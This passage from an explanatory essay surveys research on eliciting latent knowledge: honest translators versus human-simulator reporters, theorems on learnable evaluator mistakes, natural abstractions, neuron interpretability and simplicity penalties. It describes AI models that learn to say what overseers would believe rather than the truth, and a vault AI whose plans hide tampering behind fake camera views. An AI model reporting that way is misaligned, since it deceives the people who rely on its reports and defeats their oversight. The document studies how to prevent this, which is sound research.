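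They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The critic can often persuade people to withhold judgement without doing much harm, as long as enough confident cases remain. And if a few bad labels would be enough to make training produce the simulator, those labels should have an unusually large influence on the reporter, so researchers could find them and recheck or discard them.

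The more data the reporter needs, the more careful people must be. ARC mentions an error rate of one in a billion for a billion labels, but at that rate the expected number of errors is one, and the chance of no errors is about 37%. If the reporter needed only 10,000 labels, an error rate of one in 100,000 would give about a 90% chance of no errors. ARC suspects that honest reporters will need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where translation is complicated.

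The main reason ARC puts errors second is that a strong enough inductive bias could outweigh a few of them. Suppose that a builder adds a regularizer with weight λ and that a fraction ε of the labels are predictably wrong, so that the direct translator has error ε and the human simulator has error 0. The direct translator then gets the lower total loss if

ε < λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty)

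If the simulator has the larger penalty, there is some margin for labeling mistakes. If the translator's penalty is as large or larger, no amount of care with the labels will help until somebody finds a better penalty. This seems a good reason for ARC's priorities, but it also means the premise about mistakes is too strong as stated, since predictable mistakes always help the simulator without always deciding the outcome.

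### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

A predictor that watches a world full of people needs a good model of how they behave. The reporter might use this model instead of building its own, which researchers call *weight sharing* because both then use the same network parameters. Christiano and colleagues consider this "almost inevitable" if the predictor and reporter are trained together. Weight sharing removes the most obvious argument for expecting an honest reporter, which is that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The predictor already contains that model, so the reporter only has to connect to it.

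In his earlier writing, Christiano had in mind a reporter that shares weights with the predictor and borrows its model of people, and ARC takes this version to be implicit in Yudkowsky's writing. But ARC's report concentrates on a reporter that simulates people on its own. Methods that stop a reporter from borrowing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from building its own, which could still be simpler than honest translation. Methods that stop it from building one would have to use something other than simplicity, and they would probably prevent borrowing too, since the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects. The version without borrowing is also more general, because it applies even when the predictor has no model of people.

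This ordering depends on honest translation being more complicated than a model of human reasoning, which is also disputed. If translation is fairly simple, a complexity penalty defeats a simulator that must build its own model of human reasoning, but it might not defeat one that borrows that model from the network being translated. A critic who thinks real networks will be easy to translate should therefore worry more about weight sharing than ARC did. Borrowing is the more realistic case for today's language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

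Sharing could conceivably help the builder, because some counterexamples need a predictor that is very simple to describe, and a predictor that contains people can't be that simple. ARC doubts that this gains much and calls such gains "treading water". Both reporters fully describe how the people inside the predictor answer questions, but the simulator needs less to do so, so the translator still has to beat the simulator on the rest of the predictor.

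### The argument as a theorem

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues formalized much of this mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. In the diagram for ELK, D is the agent's answer, Y is the true value of what is being asked about, and E is the evaluator's opinion. The score is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. If Y is latent for the developers, no arrow runs from Y to the score.

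An *agent* in this framework is a rule that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment's probabilities. It is *robustly capable* on a set of such changes if its policy gets the highest possible expected score under each. A *training strategy* consists of a score, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a new agent.

An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat one of their rare mistakes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are true whenever its observations settle the question. The proof covers almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which an answer affects only the score. So if developers can tell which answers are true, rewarding those answers also rewards honesty.

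A further theorem deals with mistakes. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given everything the agent observes,

most likely value of E ≠ most likely value of Y

If a learnable mistake occurs anywhere in training, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer there instead of the honest one. When an evaluator gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time, an agent that knows the true answer still does best by giving it, because it is the best guess at the evaluator's opinion. If the error rate is 60%, the false answer is the better guess. Yudkowsky's banana peel is therefore a learnable mistake only if the agent can see the peel and the peel makes a wrong press more likely than not. Fewer mistakes matter under the theorem than in Yudkowsky's argument because the theorem's agents state a single answer. If training scored them on probabilities, even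 a predictable 30% error rate would favour modelling the evaluator.

The theorem applies only to agents that get the highest possible score, so it does not rule out ARC's margin for mistakes. A regularizer can make training produce an agent that scores slightly below the maximum, and that agent could be an honest reporter.

The paper takes its title from a result about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goals of answering truthfully and matching the evaluator then have exactly the same best policies throughout training but different ones afterwards. A training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the one that matches the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy of this kind, using only feedback on behaviour, can guarantee an honest agent.

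The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the indifference assumption. A strategy is defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. It follows almost immediately that it may output the bad one. The theorem gives no probability for this, and a builder can avoid the conclusion by showing that gradient descent favours honest reporters or by adding a penalty that depends on the reporter's internal workings. ARC had already pointed out this limitation when it discussed inductive bias.

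The formal version shows that the human simulator problem arises even without an ontology mismatch, because the evaluator can't see everything that matters. Denying that predictors think in alien concepts therefore doesn't answer the original counterexample. It does weaken the counterexample based on the better simulator, which fails only when the predictor knows something that people's own model of the world leaves out.

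## Whether real predictors would think so unlike people

ARC's hypothetical predictors represent things that don't fit human concepts. Critics object that no trained network works by doing inference in a single Bayes net, and that a real predictor's concepts wouldn't be so foreign that nobody could find the one for the diamond.

### Tidy nets and messy networks

Christiano and colleagues agree that the first complaint is true of real networks. They expect a trained model to rely on shortcuts and correlations, to use different models in different situations, and perhaps to do deduction or further learning while it runs. One reader of the report wondered whether anyone had used gradient descent to learn which nodes in a Bayes net point to which, since an arrow is either there or not and gradient descent works by small adjustments. Christiano replied on the forum that ARC imagined training an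 ordinary opaque network, with the breaker supposing that its internal workings amount to inference in a model it has learned. He didn't think this was "a particularly realistic possibility", but he expected that a method that failed here would also fail in messier, more realistic cases.

ARC gives two reasons for taking the tidy case seriously. The more modest one is that a messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, so a solution would have to handle it. ARC also considered other simple minds, such as one that deduces everything from a set of axioms, and found that much the same counterexamples applied, so the problem doesn't seem to depend on probabilities. But these minds all have one explicit model of the world and one general procedure for drawing conclusions from it. If a real network reasons like this about traffic but uses shortcuts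 for cameras, we can't infer much about camera tampering from this argument.

The more ambitious reason is that a method that fails on a simple predictor is unlikely to work on a complex one. Christiano and colleagues say it would be weird for a reporter to succeed with realistic predictors and fail with this simple one. In his methodology post, Christiano adds that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works because a model's thinking is complex. He finds it more plausible that a scheme would work for simple thinking and fail for complex thinking, in which case researchers would go on to study the complex cases.

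This is a sensible rule of thumb, but some methods do depend on the predictor being messy. One of ARC's own proposals, which penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors, does so to some extent. ARC's counterexample to it needs a predictor that is very simple to describe, so the breaker could not use that counterexample if the predictor were messy.

Christiano's defence of simple cases leaves another gap. He grants that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* piece with a given desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but thinks it is less likely that *every* piece will have it. Someone who wants to audit all of the AI's thinking needs every piece to have the property, but someone who only wants to know whether the diamond is in the room may need just one. If a network stores that fact in five places, the builder has five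 chances to find it. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a reporter to answer a single precise question, because they could then use its trusted answers to help train a general reporter. A breaker can reply that nobody would know which of the five places to trust, but that problem would arise in a tidy network too.

The claim that messiness only delays failure depends on an assumption too, namely that the part of the network that forms a unified model of the world keeps growing as the network does. In ARC's example of a method that fails at 10⁹ parameters in a Bayes net and 10¹² in a messy network, about one parameter in a thousand belongs to that part. If that fraction stays the same as networks grow, the method eventually fails. If it falls tenfold each time the network grows tenfold, the unified part doesn't grow and the method might never fail. The method might also fail early,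 if better predictors need more coherent models. ARC offers the numbers as a caricature, so we can't use them to tell which of these is right.

The questioner who asked why ARC models people as Bayes nets also argued that Bayes nets can't be the worst case, because a method that survives the worst case survives every case, and one that works for Bayes nets might still fail for other minds. Cotra answered that Bayes nets were only the breaker's first choice, and that the breaker could add complications once a builder had dealt with them. Christiano thought it very plausible that a solution for people who use Bayes nets would later fail for people who don't. He thought it even more likely that a builder would propose something that relies on abilities the Bayes net leaves out, which the rules allow. But if the problem turned out to be impossible, he expected it would most likely be impossible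 for people who use Bayes nets too.

So the tidy case is a reasonable first test for a general method, but failing it is a poor reason to give up on a method designed to exploit how real networks store information.

### What science can't learn as cheaply

ARC turned to alien concepts only after the builder had tried to improve people's understanding. The operator's traps can't catch a reporter that reasons perfectly well with human concepts, so the builder uses AI assistants to give the operator better concepts. The assistants help people do science, which for ARC covers everything from reading a book to running an experiment. The operator can then set traps that depend on new discoveries, and a simulator that still uses the old human concepts gets the labels wrong.

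ARC makes this round easy for the builder by assuming that the assistants are honest and as helpful as their abilities allow. Christiano and colleagues have in mind schemes such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and amplification, which splits a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. They want to show that a difficulty remains even if these schemes work, though they don't claim that the schemes do work.

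"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the difficulty with protein folding, where training a network to predict a protein's shape may take less computation than training one that can also explain it. The report describes a possible future in which the best way to study biology is to train large networks on living systems, and people might understand nothing about these networks except that they predict well. The unwanted reporter now reasons as well as it can in the best Bayes net that people could have reached with the available computation. Its answers look right to everyone, including the assistants, until the vault's AI exploits something outside that net.

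Christiano's methodology post suggests why an assistant might not be able to learn whatever the predictor learned and then explain it. Finding a good model can take far more computation than an AI does on any one occasion, and the intermediate results may be too numerous to store in its weights. In that case, the assistant couldn't retrace the search piece by piece, just as someone with good eyesight can't reconstruct the evolution of the eye.

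This counterexample depends on the requirement that solutions be competitive, and a commenter asked ARC whether it regarded ELK without that requirement as solved. A critic can therefore accept that a predictor's knowledge would be strange and dispute only how much work it would take to explain. The protein example makes it plausible that explanation sometimes takes more work than prediction. It is weaker evidence that explanation would take much more work for cameras and burglars, which people already understand rather well.

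### A model without diamonds

Imitative generalization, the method for which Christiano told his story about simulated atoms, is based on the idea that people might use gradient descent, which is good at finding models, to improve their own. ARC's version searches over possible changes to the human net, using a trained model to forecast how well a person with AI assistants would predict the data after adopting each one. The builder hopes the selected change will teach people about transistors, for example, without changing their ideas of diamonds and robbers.

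In the breaker's worst case, the best net has no node for a diamond or a robber. Alternatively, it might keep those nodes but change what they mean, which ARC considers just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For example, a node labelled "diamond" could come to mean whatever makes the camera show something sparkling. A person who adopts such a net can predict the video very well but cannot label a hidden theft.

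ARC thinks people might still be able to understand such a net, because they can inspect it once they have it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of our universe by aliens who are simulating it, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules from the inside might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation run and look for the parts that correspond to ordinary things, and the right match might "click into place" within a few years. If people could reliably recognise the right match, a builder might be able to turn their method into a loss function for training the reporter.

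This is encouraging, but ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise the right match in any net a breaker might propose, and it didn't have one. The builder is therefore still in the game's starting position, with a net that predicts well and labels that fit both an honest translation and a human simulator. ARC calls finding the right match *ontology identification*. In 2021 it couldn't tell whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

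A less ambitious builder might use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and never train a single incomprehensible model of everything. ARC set this approach aside because it wanted a method that would still work if broad, incomprehensible models turned out to be the most useful ones. A critic who expects useful AI to consist of many narrow models disagrees with ARC, though ARC never claimed that broad models were inevitable.

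### Atoms, memes and mess

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways in which a predictor's concepts might differ from ours. The best known is a difference in physics, as with a predictor that thinks in atoms, but they don't expect this to happen. In a footnote, they say it would be an unusually good case for science, because scientists can track how new structures make up the old ones. They also expect a suitable penalty to make the correct translation relatively easy to pick out. The builder should therefore do comparatively well on the example that makes ELK easiest to picture.

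The predictor's concepts might instead be more abstract than ours. ARC imagines an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Somebody could in principle translate these forecasts into statements about individuals, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. The danger is that a reporter would learn only to predict what people say.

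ARC worries far more about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. A person might not even recognise them as abstractions. The predictor might mix general rules for thinking with beliefs about particular things, or it might work directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. ARC's researchers say they are mostly concerned about models that "we just don't have the language to talk about easily".

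Anyone can check the physics story for contradictions, but ARC thinks it unlikely. Nobody can describe the mismatch ARC takes most seriously well enough to check it. Christiano and colleagues point to the language models of 2021 rather than tell a story about it. Researchers could recognise some of the computation in those models but not the rest. The models might have been using mostly human concepts that nobody had located yet, or working partly in alien ways with no short explanation. ARC considered both plausible, and thought that models might become harder to understand as they matched and then surpassed people. Since ARC bases its main worry on real networks, research on them can count against it.

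### The case for shared concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is the best-known proponent of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. He doesn't think this makes alignment easy, and ARC cites his view that much of the problem is working out what human concepts correspond to in an AI's model of the world.

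*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives several kinds of evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. Researchers can graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks, which suggests that different networks represent things in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default, but that nobody has had the mathematics to guarantee it.

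Their theorem supplies a guarantee under certain conditions. In ELK terms, suppose a person and a predictor assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different latent variables. Call the person's latent variable Λ. It is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
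- Redundancy: either observable is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas, either one is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the state of one portion provides no further information about the state of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural and the predictor's latent variable satisfies mediation, then the predictor's variable determines Λ. Mediation requires all the information that X₁ and X₂ share to pass through the predictor's variable. X₁ and X₂ each reveal the temperature, so the predictor's variable must determine the temperature too, however strange that variable looks.

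They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. A predictor could use X₁ as its latent variable, because once X₁ is known, learning it again adds no information about X₂. If X₁ alone doesn't determine the person's concept, that concept can't be recovered from this predictor's latent variable. The theorem covers even the most awkward predictor that fits the assumptions, the kind ARC's breaker would propose, so a builder who satisfied its conditions would have an answer to the worst case.

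Whether a diamond's location satisfies them depends on the choice of observables. Let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches of the vault's video, both after a thief has put up a fake screen. Neither stretch reveals where the diamond is, so redundancy fails. If it held, anyone could work out the diamond's location from the video, and the owner wouldn't need a reporter. Small errors don't rescue the guarantee either. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits of remaining uncertainty, and if one vault in a thousand that looks safe has been robbed behind a perfect screen, the uncertainty is only

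−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

An approximate guarantee that loose would allow a predictor whose latent variable missed these thefts entirely, and the vault's search looks for exactly such cases.

A builder could choose better observables, such as the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the robber's bag, which reveal the diamond's location even when the camera doesn't. But the person and the predictor would then have to agree about these observables, and a predictor trained only on video gets no direct feedback on its predictions of them. It is also doubtful that the two would agree about them for the plans that matter, because the predictor can foresee results of the actuator commands that a person can't.

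The theorem gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a precise form and shows that a predictor can have a very strange internal vocabulary from which familiar concepts can still be recovered. But it doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, which is the difficulty ARC's next counterexamples raise, and it doesn't show that training would favour the honest translation. I expect "diamond" to pass some version of the theorem's test in ordinary circumstances. That is a reason to doubt that the concept would vanish altogether, but a much weaker reason to trust a reporter when somebody has hidden the theft.

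### Training for familiar concepts

If a predictor doesn't develop human concepts on its own, perhaps a builder can train it to. A commenter on the report proposed scoring a predictor partly on how easily people could study its internals. An AI with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched nothing familiar.

Cotra replied that this could make the predictor worse. The net that predicts best might be incomprehensible, and a developer who insisted on familiar concepts could lose to one who didn't. She allowed that the idea might work in practice if the predictor got only slightly worse and developers agreed not to take the scarier approach, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

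The commenter asked why this was any worse than ARC's own penalties, which also push training away from the most efficient solution. Xu answered that those penalties apply only to the reporter. If training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, about 9%. Forcing the predictor to think like a person, however, could take away the concepts that make it efficient.

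Christiano had a different worry, that rewarding a predictor in training for having interesting neurons may produce neurons designed to look interesting that play no part in the predictions. To prevent this, the builder has to define what it means for a neuron to be connected to the real computation in the right way, and ARC had no good candidate definition. Christiano thought the proposal might work if the people studying the network were skilled enough, but then its success would depend mostly on advances in interpretability that hadn't happened yet. In the hard case, the builder would have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs about as well.

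This claim is as broad as the claim that science can learn whatever gradient descent can, and builders have little hope of proving it. But the harm the penalty does can be measured. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is mostly right, useful predictors already have familiar concepts, so the penalty should do little harm.

### What researchers have found inside networks

For several years, most researchers who study the insides of networks thought that single neurons were the wrong units to study. Their best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever those concepts won't interfere. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a *sparse autoencoder*,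 to separate the network's activity into individual concepts. Superposition would support a breaker's case, because it would mean that familiar concepts were scattered through the network in an arbitrary code.

Evidence against this view built up during 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using the features from a sparse autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of those examples. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats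 and cars.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but 99–100% of those in the new network's last layer were easy to interpret. The changes were designed to help deep layers learn, and the interpretability was a side effect. This is a small piece of evidence against ARC's assumption that using familiar concepts would reduce a model's performance, since here the interpretable neurons accompanied better training.

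Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function (he counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles). About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that begin detecting related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

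His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied a different Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do, and another model used these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

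That last test partly addresses a worry of ARC's. Christiano and colleagues had warned that a reporter can easily "make up" the structure researchers are looking for when familiar concepts are a very complicated function of a network's internals. An agent that had merely made up a neuron's role would have trouble writing text that drives the neuron's activation to record levels.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get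 a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact.

This matters for ELK because ARC's easy case was a fact stored in a single neuron and its hard case was a fact spread over very many unfamiliar quantities. In Shone and Dunlap's results, facts are spread out, but over familiar quantities. Together with the other results, I think this makes a thoroughly messy mismatch look less likely in today's language models than it did in 2021. A builder who wants to win at step five can now name a definite fact about training, namely that most of a network's strong activity has a short human description.

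A breaker can still propose plenty of counterexamples. The measurements are mostly averages, so a rare fact about tampering with one kind of camera could be missing even though loss rises by only 2.9%. Telling the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is also a fairly easy test. A neuron that tracks whether a diamond is present and one that tracks whether a person would believe so will fire on nearly all the same passages, so both could be described as "diamond". Experiments that train probes to find truthful answers address that distinction more directly.

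Understanding the parts of a network doesn't guarantee understanding its computation either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied connections that can look important but are useless or harmful to the model. Two parts of a network may be strongly connected even though they are never active together on real data, so someone reading the connections would infer a relationship that plays no role in what the model does. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one can know what each part does without knowing how the parts work together to produce the model's output.

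The practical results are mixed too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. This is useful for safety work, but the better detectors needed labels, and in ELK nobody can label the cases that matter.

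The familiar concepts found in these networks may have come from their training data. Language models learn from human writing, and InceptionV1 learned from pictures that people had sorted into categories. A predictor trained on raw video of a vault would get much less of this human guidance. Wentworth would expect it to learn the concept of a diamond anyway, because that concept is a useful way to summarise the world, but evidence from networks trained on human words and labels can't show whether he is right.

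### Stronger models

ARC expected the worst mismatches in models that had surpassed people, but the evidence on neurons comes from models that outsiders can inspect. Cammarata reports similar results in networks with up to trillions of parameters, and his retrained image networks stayed readable over a 300-fold range of sizes. These results count against the simple idea that bigger networks are more alien.

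Size may still make translation harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a reporter for a larger model may have to combine many more of them to answer a question. ARC's counterexample to simplicity penalties is based on the predictor's size.

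The leading laboratories' own models may also be built differently. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on their private architectures. The author thinks it reasonable to expect some of the work to carry over, at least until fully recurrent networks, which feed their own internal states back into themselves, become the norm.

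Anthropic's interpretability team, which can study such models, has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This unwritten reasoning might use the same familiar concepts as written reasoning, but overseers have to look for it in the activations. Whether strong models think in human terms therefore matters more than it did when ARC first raised the question.

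It would help to study a network that predicts something no person yet understands, and to see whether the neurons it uses for this also have short descriptions. The protein-folding networks in ARC's example would be a natural place to start.

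## Simplicity penalties and the very large predictor

Even if a predictor contains the concept of a diamond, it might take a long description to link its internals to the human word. That is a problem if the builder tries to favour honesty in the most obvious way, by penalising complicated reporters.

The hope is that a direct translator only has to specify which of the predictor's variables correspond to concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". It can leave out the facts that robbers want diamonds and that screens block cameras, because the predictor's computation already includes them. A human simulator has to include all such beliefs.

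Several ordinary training techniques penalise complexity in some sense. Early stopping ends training before a network has time to fit elaborate patterns, and weight decay pulls its parameters towards zero. The pseudocode in ARC's report uses the sum of the reporter's squared parameters as the penalty.

This is a crude measure, since a network can compute something intricate with small parameters, and Christiano and colleagues say it is probably not the most realistic choice. They don't specify a better one because they think essentially every penalty of this kind fails in the same way. The argument is easier to follow if "size" means the number of bits in the shortest description of a reporter.

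The builder can increase the translator's advantage by narrowing the range of questions the reporter must answer. They could train a reporter that only says where diamonds are, or one that answers a single exact question. The translator then needs only a few entries, but the simulator stays nearly as large, because a person judging from a video whether the diamond is safe might draw on almost anything they know.

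### Enlarging the predictor

The breaker responds by keeping the human the same and making the predictor bigger. The simulator's size depends only on the human's Bayes net, so it doesn't change. The translator has to connect human concepts to whatever the predictor uses, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how complicated those connections could become. Eventually the translator becomes larger than the simulator, even for one narrow kind of question.

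They illustrate this with a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the room as solid bodies, the translator only has to specify which bodies are people. If it models the room as molecules, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a solid body. The predictor could also use lower layers, such as atoms or fields. Each extra layer makes the translator more complex but not the simulator, which uses the same video every time.

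Christiano and colleagues concede that this example "isn't particularly realistic" and that nobody could scale it up indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They also expect other mismatches to complicate translation, and note that the insides of existing deep learning models already look complicated enough to make this plausible.

The example also works less well for diamonds than for people. A reporter can find diamonds among atoms using a very short definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four neighbours in a repeating lattice), but nobody has a comparable definition of a person.

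### Objects made of cells

ARC worked out a more precise case in the Game of Life to replace an earlier attempt. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the earlier attempt, came out of a week's work with Christiano. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

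The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. (In a later example, from Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the observers have two sensors that each watch one cell.) The predictor has learned the true rules. It assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, and uses them to forecast the next counts.

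People explain the same counts by means of objects. They call a region "active" or "stable" when it confuses them, and they recognise five definite kinds of thing:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | How often an active region produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | 2% of steps |
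| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | 0.1% of steps |

Suppose someone asks for the probability that object o is at place x at time t. Let c stand for a possible history of the cells. The two reporters compute

translator's answer = Σ P_AI(c) × [o's cell pattern is at x at time t in c]

simulator's answer = Σ P_AI(c) × P_H(o is at x at time t | the counts that c produces)

Each sum runs over all the histories to which the predictor assigns nonzero probability, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The translator checks the cells for the object. The simulator keeps only the counts and computes what a person would conclude from them. If the predictor assigns probability 1 to some other arrangement of cells producing the counts people expect from a D, the translator answers 0, while the simulator might answer 0.95 if a person would be that sure.

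Most parts of both reporters are small, such as the instructions for reading counts off the grid. The large part is a list of the cells that make up each object in the translator, and the human theory of how objects behave in the simulator. Christiano and colleagues then imagine much bigger objects, such as enormous spaceships (the Game of Life term for patterns that travel). The list grows in proportion to the number of cells, but they expect the theory to grow more slowly, since a person can describe the path of a huge spaceship as briefly as that of a small one.

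They give no figures. As a purely illustrative example, suppose that objects of n cells cost the translator n bits and the simulator 1,000√n bits. The costs are equal when

n = 1,000√n, so √n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000.

| Cells per object | Translator's cost in bits | Simulator's cost in bits | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Translator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
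| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Simulator |

Computation time could cross over in much the same way, because the translator has to check every cell of a pattern.

The assumption that the translator's list grows in proportion to n is true of most patterns. There are 2ⁿ ways to fill n cells but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one pattern in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But people do not name patterns at random. They name things that recur, and these often have a repeated structure, like a diamond's lattice, or a common origin that a short description could use. The breaker can stipulate, without contradiction, objects that recur and have no short description, but a critic can fairly say that such objects are rarer than the example suggests.

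### How much growth the argument needs

Under the worst-case standard, the breaker needs only one plausible predictor for which the translator is larger than the human simulator. If the translator could grow without limit, such a predictor would exist however large the human model was. If the translator stops growing at some point, the breaker has to argue that it becomes larger than the simulator before then. In the illustrative figures, if no object could have more than 500,000 cells, the translator would always be smaller and the penalty would always work.

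The simulator may grow as well. A commenter on the report pointed out that, once the builder brings in AI assistants, the dangerous simulator imitates a person who has learned everything those assistants could teach. A larger computing budget should allow more teaching and so require a larger simulator. One of the report's authors agreed that this was true to some extent but doubted that the simulator would keep growing without limit, because there may be a fixed ceiling on the complexity of the best account people can reach by doing science. The author also expected the assistants to share most of their parameters with the predictor, which would then already contain much of what they taught. Like weight sharing in general, this would shrink the simulator and bring the crossover closer.

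A related dispute is whether translation can require more computation than the predictor. In another forum discussion, one of the authors said that the reporter's computation could become arbitrarily large, but perhaps not arbitrarily large relative to the predictor's. It might always be 0.1% of the predictor's computation, for example. The author reasoned that if a predictor only "knows" what it uses to improve its forecasts, then extracting that knowledge shouldn't take more computation than the predictor used, apart from an amount that depends on the human's model.

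A later forum post disputed this. A predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries without working out whether the diamond is inside the vault. An honest reporter then has to work that out itself, and there is no limit to how complicated such steps can be across all possible questions. The post accepted that there is a limit for any fixed list of questions, since each question can be broken into parts until the predictor already represents the answers. A fixed list suits the SmartVault fairly well, because the owner mostly wants to ask about the diamond.

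Translation could come to need more parameters than the human model even if it remained a fixed fraction of the predictor's size. If the same 0.1% applied to size and the human model took 10⁹ parameters, translation would need more once the predictor passed 10¹² parameters. The 0.1% was only an example, so this calculation doesn't show when the crossover would happen in practice.

The largest Gemma 3 model uses about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, which is weak evidence that translators grow too. But that count covers everything the model needs to predict text, and the number of neurons relevant to one question might grow much more slowly or not at all. Researchers could investigate this directly by finding the smallest reporter that answers a fixed question accurately for each of several models of increasing size.

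The counterexample therefore defeats the claim that a complexity penalty *guarantees* honesty. It is a much weaker objection to the view that the penalty will work on the models people actually build, because the crossover might occur only in larger models.

### Making the reporter describe the predictor

A size penalty treats a reporter the same regardless of the predictor it is attached to. Some later writers argued that no method with this feature can reliably find the direct translator in the worst case, because a ranking of reporters that works for one predictor may fail for another. ARC had already tried making the penalty depend on the predictor.

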